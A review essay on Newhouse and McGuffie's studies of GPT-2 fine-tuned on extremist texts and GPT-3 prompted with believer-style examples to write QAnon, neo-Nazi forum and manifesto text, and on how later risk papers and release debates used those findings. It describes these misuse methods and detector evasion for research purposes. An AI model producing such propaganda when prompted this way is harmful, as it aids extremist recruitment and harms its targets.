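# The influence of Alex Newhouse and Kris McGuffie's GPT-3 radicalization research on debates about language model risk

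## What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 experiments tested and found

In 2019 and 2020, a few extremism researchers tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3, two text-writing programs from OpenAI, could produce extremist propaganda. They worked at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. Two much-cited papers on the harms of such programs later drew on their results, as did people debating how openly companies should release these programs.

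The Middlebury Institute chose Jason Blazakis, who had run the US State Department's office for counterterrorism finance and designations, to direct CTEC when it revived and renamed the centre. Kris McGuffie was deputy director, and Alex Newhouse, a recent graduate of the institute, researched online extremism. All three wrote the GPT-2 study, and McGuffie and Newhouse wrote the GPT-3 study. When CTEC announced the first study, it said the research started from the premise that the most radical communities are among the earliest to adopt new information technology.

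### Language models, fine-tuning and prompting

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models: programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

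p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the training texts likely continuations. The largest GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Users can steer such a model towards a particular kind of writing by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it writes like them. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In prompting, the user describes the task in words, with no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. The examples work because they are among the earlier tokens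 in the formula above, so they change the probabilities of the tokens that follow. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

Fine-tuning a model requires a collection of texts, computing time and some technical skill. A would-be propagandist can prompt one much more easily, by pasting a few samples into a text box.

### The 2019 study: four fine-tuned models

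OpenAI gave CTEC, a research partner, access to GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the model's release, included CTEC's account as an appendix. CTEC also issued its own report, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*.

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie assembled four sets of extremist texts: white supremacist (which they labelled right-wing extremist), Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. The Marxist-Leninist set included Lenin's writing on imperialism, Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book* and a treatise by Peru's Shining Path. The white supremacist set included manifestos by mass killers. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set.

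The researchers collected about 50 long outputs from each model, all starting from the same neutral opening about the greatest danger facing the world. For each output, they used the last sentence of the model's reply as the next prompt, repeated this three times, and joined the four pieces into one text. This let them see whether a model's writing stayed coherent beyond a single passage, and gave them more text to analyse. They also gathered several dozen unprompted samples per model.

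The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the outputs were ideologically consistent with one another and with the texts used to fine-tune the models. They considered an "ideology score" too imprecise to be useful, so they measured vocabulary instead. Their first measure, tf-idf, gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one body of text but rare in the others, so a term used by only one movement scores higher than a common word like "people". The ten top-ranked terms from each fine-tuned model matched its ideology, while unmodified GPT-2 produced a mix of topics.

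The second measure was topic clustering, in which an algorithm sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, without information about which model wrote them. One such algorithm, limited to four topics, sorted the outputs into clear groups. A second algorithm produced less clear groups. One of its topics was plainly Marxist (imperialism, proletariat, bourgeoisie) and another plainly jihadist. A third contained everyday words such as "say", "time" and "go", and the fourth combined "european" and "nation" with "anarchist". The researchers acknowledged that right-wing extremism did not emerge as a separate topic. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had learned two of the four ideologies' vocabularies more distinctly than the other two.

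Vocabulary is also an easy test to pass, because a text can use all the right words and still make no sense, as the samples CTEC printed show. The jihadist model's output calls for support for the caliphate, drifts into gibberish and ends by disparaging men it had seemed to be promoting. The anarchist sample reads like a newspaper column on income inequality, includes a garbled statistic about Canada and contains little that an anarchist would recognise. One right-wing output attacks Christianity for several lines before it returns to attacking Islam. CTEC traced this to a manifesto in the training set whose author had set out opponents' arguments in order to rebut them, and the model had imitated both sides. The Marxist-Leninist sample is the most coherent.

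CTEC judged that such inconsistencies were few and concluded that fine-tuned GPT-2 could produce "substantively consistent text". The word counts reasonably support this conclusion, but they do not show that anyone in these movements would have accepted the text as their own.

### What the detector caught

The researchers also tested whether a detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, would catch the output. They used Grover, a model built by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues to both write and recognise fake news articles (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). In that paper's tests, Grover was trained on 5,000 of its own articles and then told machine-written news from human-written news with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best rival detectors.

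CTEC tested the public web version of Grover on extremist prose, rather than news, from models whose output it had never seen. Grover missed most of the text from the fine-tuned models, and did much worse on it than on text from unmodified GPT-2. CTEC's explanation was that detectors of this kind learn the quirks of particular models, and fine-tuning changes those quirks. Solaiman and colleagues saw a similar effect. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector based on the original model dropped to 76 percent.

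However, almost all of Grover's errors were machine-written texts labelled as human. It labelled human-written text correctly nearly 100 percent of the time, so CTEC did not regard the result as a complete failure. Someone investigating a network of accounts does not need to classify every post. If a detector almost never mislabels human writing, an expert has grounds to suspect that a language model is being used when even one or two percent of a network's posts are flagged as machine-written.

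The reasoning is good, but it depends on false alarms being rare. Suppose a network publishes 1,000 posts and the detector flags 20. If the detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, a network of human writers would have produced about one flag, so 20 is a striking result. If it wrongly flags one in 50, human writers would also have produced about 20 flags, and the finding is worthless. CTEC described its sample as small, and a small sample cannot distinguish these cases. Even a detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, have a false alarm rate of about 1.5 percent, which is as large as the signal CTEC hoped to use. The idea needed a trial on thousands of genuine extremist posts. CTEC itself thought it unrealistic to use the detectors of 2019 to catch fake extremist text in real time.

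### The 2020 study: prompts in place of training

GPT-3 made most of this preparation unnecessary. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (September 2020), McGuffie and Newhouse reported tests they had run through OpenAI's academic access programme. They wrote that fine-tuning GPT-2 on manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the resources of a group without state backing. The resulting model could write only in the style of a manifesto, whatever the prompt, and a model fine-tuned for one ideology was hard to convert to another. With GPT-3, they changed the ideology, format or language by changing the prompt.

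The clearest demonstration concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts by someone claiming inside knowledge of the Trump administration. The researchers first asked GPT-3 whether QAnon was really a military intelligence official, with no examples in the prompt. Its answer was that there was no evidence for this and that the posts were vague enough to support many readings. They then added three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view to the start of the prompt and asked again. This time the answer was yes, and it described QAnon as a senior government insider exposing the "Deep State". The examples also changed the answer to whether QAnon was anti-Semitic, from a statement that QAnon had posted anti-Semitic comments to a denial like one a follower might give. When the researchers moved on to vaccines and public figures, the answers stayed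 consistent with the conspiracy theory.

The QAnon comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the two studies, since the model and the questions stayed the same and only the three examples changed. It indicates that GPT-3 had learned both to describe QAnon as an outsider would and to talk about it as a believer would, and that a short prompt was enough to select one of them. McGuffie and Newhouse did not report how often the switch worked over repeated runs, which matters because GPT-3's output is partly random.

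They tried several other formats:

- **Factual questions.** With no examples, GPT-3 answered questions about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, and the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi group. The researchers called the answers generally correct and highly accurate, respectively, but published no tally, and there were slips. One answer made the neo-Nazi writer James Mason leader of the American Nazi Party, which Mason never was.
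- **Forum threads.** From excerpts of Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017, GPT-3 continued conversations in several distinct voices and invented new topics with opening posts. The limit on prompt length ruled out imitating a long thread in full.
- **Russian-language posts.** After two genuine anti-Semitic posts in Russian, the model wrote further Russian comments to order from English descriptions. They contained more grammatical errors than its English but remained understandable.
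- **Manifestos.** Given the opening paragraph of one mass shooter's manifesto, GPT-3 produced polemics in a range of styles, among them those of a sovereign citizen, who rejects all government authority, and an anarcho-primitivist, who wants to abandon modern technology.

The forum threads mattered most to the argument. McGuffie and Newhouse held that people usually radicalize more through social contact, or what feels like it, than by reading a single document. If so, a program that can imitate a group of like-minded people would be more useful to a recruiter than one that writes tracts. The GPT-2 models had written only in the style of tracts.

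The researchers defined radicalization as a process in which a person becomes increasingly committed to violent extremism. They judged the outputs by four characteristics drawn from the literature on online radicalization. They asked whether a text helps create a strong group identity, with some variety of opinion inside a narrow ideology, and whether it imitates real engagement in what looks like a large movement. They also asked whether it enables anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often, and whether it regularly and consistently passes on knowledge and narratives that affect how people think, feel and behave.

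The third characteristic, anonymity, fits poorly with the others because it is a feature of the message board, and a text can do little to create it. The researchers meant that readers on anonymous boards would have more trouble telling synthetic text from genuine text. The other three are features a text or thread can have, which explains why the researchers tested conversations as well as essays.

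### What the tests left unmeasured

McGuffie and Newhouse used the four characteristics to write prompts and interpret the results, but not as a rating scale. They did not score the samples or have a second reader check their judgment, and another team could not use the paper to determine whether a later model did better or worse. They found that GPT-3 was a significant improvement on GPT-2. This is well supported for effort, since GPT-2 needed hours of training and GPT-3 needed only a few lines of prompt, but the judgment about writing quality is the two specialists' opinion.

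To avoid overstating the model's abilities, McGuffie and Newhouse included only samples from their first or second attempt at a prompt. This kept them from choosing the best of many tries, but readers can't tell from it how many prompts they tried and left out.

Neither study tested its texts on readers, though other researchers were already doing this with GPT-2 in 2019. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, whose work Solaiman and colleagues printed alongside CTEC's, showed GPT-2 news stories to 200 people for each of three model sizes. On a ten-point credibility scale, stories from the largest model averaged 6.91 and those from the smallest averaged 6.07. Several readers suspected fake news, but none said in their written comments that a machine had written it. OpenAI's report credits CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning on narrow material makes GPT-2's text seem more human, but the CTEC study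 it reprints includes no test of how human the text seemed.

CTEC also did not compare synthetic propaganda with human-written propaganda. Zellers and colleagues had made that comparison using articles from websites known for propaganda. Raters scored the original articles 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. The GPT-3 paper therefore shows that the model's output resembles extremist writing, but not whether it would perform better or worse than what extremists already post.

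McGuffie and Newhouse listed the "efficacy of the model's output in contributing to online radicalization" among the things they evaluated, but the largest gap in their tests is that they did not measure any effect on people's beliefs or behaviour. They conceded that researchers could not yet say precisely how far online material leads people to violence. They also suggested that synthetic text might fail because communities steeped in conspiracy theories distrust almost everything and might come to distrust machine-written posts too.

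The researchers knew they still needed to test the generated text on readers. In 2019 they announced a survey in which extremism experts and laypeople would try to tell real extremist texts from fake ones and would rate their coherence, fluency and style. In 2020 they recommended a survey on whether synthetic content was believable and effective on different kinds of platforms. CTEC does not appear to have published either survey. Newhouse's CV, kept current into 2026, lists both language model papers but no reader study.

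In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, a different team (Baele, Naserian and Katz, 2025) asked academics who had published on the language of ISIS magazines or of incel forums (online communities of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships) to pick out genuine texts from fakes. According to CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide to the research for practitioners, the experts attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87 percent of their evaluations, one percentage point more than for real paragraphs. Experts who knew that some texts were synthetic did only slightly better than guessing.

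That result supports CTEC's suspicion that synthetic extremist text can pass as genuine, even among specialists, but it does not confirm that prompting alone is enough to produce it. Baele and colleagues fine-tuned their model, discarded many obviously bad outputs and found that most of the rest needed small corrections by someone who knew the jargon. CREST concluded that an off-the-shelf model could not automatically mass-produce convincing extremist prose, because each movement has its own dialect and members quickly notice an outsider's mistakes.

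## How "Stochastic Parrots" and DeepMind's risk taxonomy used the findings

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, discussed the GPT-3 paper in a Twitter thread in September 2020, the month it came out. Bender called the work "really important" and concluded that systems trained on datasets too large to examine are inherently unsafe. Bender also objected to McGuffie and Newhouse's references to GPT-3's "knowledge" of conspiracy theories, rejecting them as a category error on the grounds that a program that predicts text cannot know anything.

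The objection that GPT-3 knows nothing does not undermine the experimental results. When three question-and-answer pairs reversed GPT-3's replies about QAnon, the researchers observed a change in which words were likely to follow, which does not require the model to know anything.

Bender's conclusion about datasets goes further than the experiments, because McGuffie and Newhouse looked only at GPT-3's output. Still, GPT-3 wrote like a QAnon believer after a very short prompt, so it had presumably learned the style from its training text, which OpenAI had not made available for outsiders to check.

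### The argument in "Stochastic Parrots"

Both of Bender's points reappeared six months later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru and two other researchers. They asked whether language models can be too big, and discussed the models' environmental impact and financial cost, the biases in huge web datasets, the research effort that large models absorb, and the harm that follows when people mistake synthetic text for something a person meant. They cited McGuffie and Newhouse in two places, both in the discussion of this last problem.

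The first is a sample of GPT-3's writing. Given a short prompt about Russian mercenaries, the model produced a series of questions and answers on the Wagner Group, including a long biography of its commander, Dmitry Utkin. Bender and colleagues reprinted part of this to show that GPT-3 could stay on topic and seem coherent over a whole paragraph, unlike older models, which predicted each word from at most about five previous words. In a footnote, they repeated McGuffie and Newhouse's statement that every published example came from a first or second attempt.

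"Stochastic Parrots" uses the phrase "seemingly coherent" deliberately, because it argues that readers supply much of the coherence themselves. GPT-3's biography of Utkin illustrates this better than the paper points out. It says he held a seat in the Russian parliament from 2016, which he never did, in the same matter-of-fact tone as the military posts listed after it. A reader who knows little about Wagner would notice nothing odd. The dispute over "knowledge" matters in practice here, because people who hear that GPT-3 knows about Wagner have a reason to believe the biography.

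The second citation, which takes up three sentences, concerns recruitment. It builds on the theory that people understand one another, even when reading strangers' writing, by working out what the speaker believes and intends. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model learns only which forms of words go together and has no intention to convey anything, but that readers imagine an author anyway. CTEC's experiments can neither support nor undermine the claim about readers, because they involved none. The Kreps and McCain survey fits it loosely, since none of its readers wrote that a machine was responsible.

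Bender and colleagues then considered people who want a large amount of plausible text on some subject and do not care whether it is true. They mentioned term papers and automated social media accounts, but their serious example was extremism. GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, they argued, and a group could use such text to fill its recruitment message boards. The QAnon test supports the claim about the persona. The test with threads from Iron March, the neo-Nazi forum, is better evidence for the claim about message boards because GPT-3 continued a conversation in several voices, though Bender and colleagues did not mention it. Neither test came close to showing that GPT-3 could run a board. That would take posters who remain recognisable for weeks, react to the news and answer newcomers, and GPT-3 could not take in even one long thread in full.

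The rest of the argument is mostly inference. "Stochastic Parrots" says that filling boards this way "would give such groups a cheap way to boost recruitment", because newcomers would feel that they were among many like-minded people. McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that prompting GPT-3 took less work than fine-tuning GPT-2, but not that it took less work than writing posts by hand. The idea that people are drawn to groups that seem to have many like-minded members is plausible, but it came from the existing literature on radicalization, and the experiments added no evidence for it.

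Finally, Bender and colleagues considered who would be harmed, naming first the recruits and then, probably more severely, the people those recruits attacked. This is a useful addition to the GPT-3 paper because it identifies victims who never read any synthetic text. It also fits a theme of "Stochastic Parrots", that large models often harm people who get little from them. The argument is only as strong as the claim about recruitment, and Bender and colleagues state it conditionally, saying these harms follow "if" groups use the models in this way.

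The deception works whether or not GPT-3 understands language, as long as readers take each post for the sincere opinion of a separate person. A hired writer running twenty false accounts understands every word, and would mislead newcomers to the board in the same way about how many people share their opinions.

"Stochastic Parrots" comes close to making this point in a footnote on models that developers steer towards a given style or topic. It suggests distinguishing such steering from real communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organization using it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. On a fake message board nobody is accountable, whatever happens inside the model. The theory of meaning helps explain why readers are easy to fool, but the warning about recruitment does not depend on it.

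### Size and undocumented data

The conclusion of "Stochastic Parrots" lists increases in extremist ideology among the possible harms of large language models, along with stereotyping and wrongful arrest. Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh these harms before building larger models, which made a finding about misuse part of a broader case against that direction of research.

"Stochastic Parrots" made the link to training data through what it called documentation debt, which developers build up when they collect a dataset without recording what is in it, until it is too large to document afterwards. The paper proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers. It had some evidence that the unexamined text was a problem. Gehman and colleagues had found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training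 data, and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. GPT-3's developers had filtered its web text by selecting pages that resembled GPT-2's training data.

Careful curation of training data is most relevant to CTEC's 2020 study, in which GPT-3 drew on what it had already learned. With less extremist writing in its training data, GPT-3 would probably have imitated the style less well from a short prompt. Curation is a weaker answer to the 2019 study, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts they supplied themselves. A group with its own collection of manifestos could do the same to a model whose original training data contained none.

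The comparison also limits what the finding shows about size. GPT-2 had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but could already produce recognisable propaganda after fine-tuning. GPT-3 reduced the effort required and widened the range of formats. That is still an objection to making models larger, but a weaker one than the claim that size created the danger.

"Stochastic Parrots" used a different dataset to show that crude filtering can cause problems too. The dataset's makers had removed every page containing any of about 400 forbidden words. Most concerned sex, and only a handful were racial slurs or terms connected with white supremacy. The paper suggested that this filter would also remove much writing from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. It therefore recommended that developers choose what goes into a dataset, instead of following the usual practice of collecting everything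 and then filtering it.

"Stochastic Parrots" includes two other suggestions that suit the recruitment case better, though only as questions: whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others could detect it, and whether policy could regulate its use. The paper is firmer about imitation in general, calling work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" because its effects need to be understood in advance.

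### One sentence in DeepMind's report

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the same finding for a more modest purpose. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards such as privacy leaks; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and harms relating to automation, access and the environment. The researchers wanted to give developers and the public an overview of possible problems, and said they were not weighing the risks against the benefits.

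DeepMind's taxonomy cites McGuffie and Newhouse under malicious uses, in the entry on making disinformation cheaper and more effective. One sentence on polarisation reports that simple prompting can make GPT-3 imitate the content of violent far-right communities. An appendix also lists the GPT-3 paper as evidence for this risk.

That summary is accurate, but it leaves out the conspiracy theories, the Russian-language posts, and the idea that mattered most to McGuffie and Newhouse, that a program could imitate a sympathetic crowd. That idea would have fitted in the same entry, where Weidinger and colleagues wrote that the biggest disinformation risk was arguably the creation of false "majority opinions". Their example was a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation that automated submissions had overwhelmed. Filling a recruitment board with invented members would create a similar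 false impression on a smaller scale.

The DeepMind researchers marked each of the 21 risks as "observed" or "anticipated". An observed risk had already occurred, while an anticipated one needed further work to show that it happened in the real world. They marked disinformation as anticipated and noted that more analysis was needed to establish "the likelihood and circumstances under which this is a significant concern". With this label, they accepted that GPT-3 could produce extremist text but acknowledged that they did not know whether anyone would use it for that purpose, or with what result. This is a fair reading of CTEC's evidence, and more cautious than the "would" in "Stochastic Parrots". The label is hard to reconcile with the 2017 consultation, which they described as a case where the risk had "already manifested". However, that case involved simpler bots, so it shows that people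 will fake a majority even without a language model.

They also cited a prediction, in a workshop report by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, that hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper than generating it with a model. But they suggested that a model could produce hundreds of samples for a person to choose from. They said it was unclear whether malicious groups had any incentive, financial or otherwise, to pay for access to language models when simpler methods were available.

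A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that it takes r minutes to read one sample, that a share a of the samples is good enough to post, and that a person needs w minutes to write a post from scratch. Finding one usable sample means reading 1/a of them on average, which takes r/a minutes. Leaving aside the price of the model, generating saves labour when

r/a < w, or equivalently a > r/w.

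If reading a sample takes half a minute and writing one takes five minutes, the model saves labour when more than one sample in ten is usable. Time spent correcting samples raises that threshold. McGuffie and Newhouse did not report how many of GPT-3's outputs they rejected, so their paper does not contain enough information to estimate the usable share and determine whether the model saves labour.

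### What changed in the 2022 version

The following year, the DeepMind group published a shorter version at a conference, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). It still listed 21 risks in six areas, but it left out the sentence about far-right communities and did not mention McGuffie and Newhouse's paper in the text, the table of evidence or the references. The group gave no reason, but it had much less space and cut many other examples.

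The conference paper also reclassified disinformation as an observed risk. It treats every risk as observed unless it appears in a subsection headed "Anticipated risks". Fraud, help with cyberattacks and illegitimate surveillance appear in such a subsection, but disinformation does not.

The references do not show that evidence of real campaigns had emerged in the meantime. The discussion of evidence rests on three works: the study of machine-written fake news by Zellers and colleagues, a report by Buchanan and colleagues on language models and disinformation, and a news story about a student whose GPT-3 blog post reached the top of the technology site Hacker News. Weidinger and colleagues had cited all three in 2021, when they still called the risk anticipated. The only new reference is a technical paper in the summary table, on altering language models so that they produce propaganda.

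The definition of an observed risk did change. In 2021 it depended on whether the risk had appeared in the real world. In 2022 the risk had to be "already evidenced in LMs", and a laboratory demonstration can meet that standard. McGuffie and Newhouse's results would have counted as evidence too, so readers can infer little from the new label about whether extremists had begun to use language models. Weidinger and colleagues also remained unsure about cost, and thought it "equally possible" that machines or hired writers would prove cheaper.

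The DeepMind researchers took language models as given and recommended limiting access to them and monitoring how people use them, which they called the main way to reduce the risk at that time. Bender and colleagues, in "Stochastic Parrots", instead saw extremist text as one more reason to ask whether developers should build such large models on unexamined data at all.

### The taxonomy without the example

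The shorter version, DeepMind's 2022 paper, was the starting point for the categories of harm in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Slattery and colleagues chose it because its coverage was among the most comprehensive and because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review. They sorted risks into its categories and revised the categories whenever too many risks did not fit. After several rounds they had seven domains and 24 subdomains. The seventh domain, which they added, covers failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, such as pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

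The DeepMind papers have clearly been influential. On 21 November 2025, Slattery and colleagues found 1,106 Google Scholar citations for the 2021 report and 668 for the 2022 paper. Those counts don't measure how many readers noticed the 2021 report's one sentence on extremism, which the 2022 paper does not include.

The Repository lists extremism as an example under "Exposure to toxic content", a subdomain for AI systems that show harmful material to their users. McGuffie and Newhouse instead described a user who wants extremist text and passes it to people who do not know where it came from. That risk would fit best under the subdomain on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, which includes propaganda. However, the detailed description of that subdomain covers phishing, state surveillance, elections and political bots, and does not mention recruitment by extremist groups.

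The placement could matter in practice because Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A reviewer who looks for extremism under toxic content will ask whether the system might show such material to an unsuspecting user. An output filter could help prevent that, and it could also help stop someone from using the system to fill a message board with extremist posts. But to catch that person, a developer would also have to look at who is requesting the text, how much of it and for what purpose.

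## How the research figured in arguments over staged release and API access

A developer can see who is requesting text from a model, and how much, only while the model runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI gave up this ability when it released GPT-2's weights in 2019, but kept it in 2020 by offering GPT-3 through an API. CTEC had early access to both models, and its findings are relevant to both decisions.

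### The GPT-2 release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI was not sure this was the right decision, and it knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that few organisations would do so at first, and that the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

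By May this had become a plan for staged release, which means publishing smaller or more restricted versions of a model first so that researchers can study the risks between releases. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It also gave four outside groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's writing, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked after fine-tuning. CTEC studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.

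In its August update, OpenAI said it planned to release the full GPT-2 model within a few months, but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change this plan. CTEC, one of the partners, found that fine-tuned GPT-2 could write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI released the full model anyway and described CTEC's finding in the announcement. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie co-wrote the accompanying report with Solaiman and colleagues, but this does not show whether they favoured the release.

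### OpenAI's reasons for publishing

The contradiction is smaller than it seems because CTEC and OpenAI were addressing different questions. CTEC had asked what GPT-2 could do, while OpenAI had to decide whether releasing the final version would make abuse much more likely, given that anyone could already download a version half its size.

OpenAI went ahead partly because it had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. CTEC's result is compatible with that, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds because hardly anyone had yet had access to the full model. Detectors would also have missed much of any misuse of the smaller versions, as Grover missed most of CTEC's fine-tuned text. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which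 the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had said that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent.

Solaiman and colleagues also reported that the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of machine learning. CTEC's experience makes this less reassuring, because three of its terrorism researchers had managed the fine-tuning on a modest rented machine. An extremist group would need only one member who could do the same and share the finished model with the rest.

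The strongest reason for release was that others could build the model themselves. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. At the end of that month, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated an open-source version. Extremists who can't build a model depend on someone else publishing one, and once a copy like Cohen's was available, OpenAI's release gave them little they couldn't already get.

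OpenAI also considered how much more credible the full model's text was than the previous version's. In the Cornell survey by Kreps and McCain, the average credibility score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August, accounted for 0.65 of the 0.84-point increase. The company said the small remaining difference made it more inclined to release the full model. In a staged release, this reasoning can miss a large cumulative change, because a developer who compares each version only with the one before may never see an increase big enough to justify stopping.

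According to the release report, CTEC had confirmed that fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text seem more human. But CTEC had tested only a detector, and a program's failure to flag a text is weak evidence of how people would judge it. Confirmation would have been a reason for more caution, because the Cornell scores, which came from news stories, might then have understated how convincing a propagandist's customised version would be.

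OpenAI gave the CTEC researchers access, published their results and listed them among its findings, but no public document shows that the results delayed the release or changed its terms. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government agency that it had become confident enough to publish when it "did not observe significant misuse effects". It gave phishing as its example of what it had feared and did not mention CTEC.

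### Critics who thought the warnings overblown

Many researchers had objected to the original decision for the opposite reason, that GPT-2 was not dangerous enough to withhold. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academics in language processing as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

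OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 caused irritation partly because AI researchers usually publish their code and trained models along with their papers, so that others can check the results. Toby Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, writes that this custom gives AI systems a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them first as scientific findings and only later as potentially hazardous machines. When a laboratory withholds a model, its colleagues must take both the result and the danger on trust. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

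CTEC's study partly answered that complaint by replacing a general worry about abusive text with a specific test that others could examine and, once the full model was public, repeat.

CTEC's research only partly rebuts Hugh Zhang's 2019 article in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang, then a Stanford researcher, argued that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals seem to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. CTEC's fine-tuned models stayed closer to their subject, but they also contradicted themselves and sometimes produced gibberish, so Zhang's point about coherence largely holds.

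Zhang argued more broadly that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. On this view, Photoshop did little harm because everyone learned that photographs can be faked, and openly publishing GPT-2 would teach the same lesson about text. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The extremist case raises a further difficulty, because public awareness might protect sceptical readers but does much less for the people whom a less sceptical reader goes on to attack.

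### Hosted access to GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface) instead of publishing the model in stages. With this kind of hosted access, customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back without having the model itself. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for its research, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse. It said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

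CTEC's GPT-2 study could have prompted the rule's mention of radicalization, though OpenAI did not say so. The GPT-3 paper cannot have, because VentureBeat quoted the rule in its report on the launch, three months before McGuffie and Newhouse published. OpenAI did document CTEC's role as a tester. Its announcement named the Middlebury Institute among the researchers in the private trial, and a version updated in September 2020 listed the institute among the academic partners that already had results.

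McGuffie and Newhouse viewed this arrangement favourably. They called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and saw the main danger in "copycat" models, imitations of GPT-3 that people would run without OpenAI's safeguards. They wrote that without such safeguards, extremists would likely succeed in using a model like GPT-3 and would need little experimentation to do so.

Their experiments do support hosted access in one respect. Few-shot prompting made propaganda easier to produce, but it requires the user to put extremist examples in the prompt. On a hosted service, the developer's staff or software can detect those examples. If someone instead fine-tunes a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer can't see the material they use. OpenAI also reviewed applications before they went live, and it considered those that let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially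 open to misuse. A tool for filling message boards would fit that description.

The evidence did not fully support the word "strong", however. OpenAI had given McGuffie and Newhouse access to the API as researchers, and they used it to produce neo-Nazi forum threads and manifestos. They did not report trying to get access under false pretences, or testing how long an unapproved user could have kept producing such material. The paper therefore shows what the safeguards would have to stop, but not how effective they would be.

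### Time, defence and control

Several critics of restricted release argued that its effect is only temporary. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release of GPT-2 had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. GPT-3 was harder to copy, but BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM in July 2022, less than two years after McGuffie and Newhouse had warned about copycats. BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3 and open-weight, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter it.

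McGuffie and Newhouse did not expect restrictions on access to last. They urged governments and companies to start work as soon as possible on public education, detection tools and new norms, before machine-written propaganda became widespread. On this view, a delay is useful only if people use the time to prepare, and the case for hosted access depends partly on what happens outside the company that provides it.

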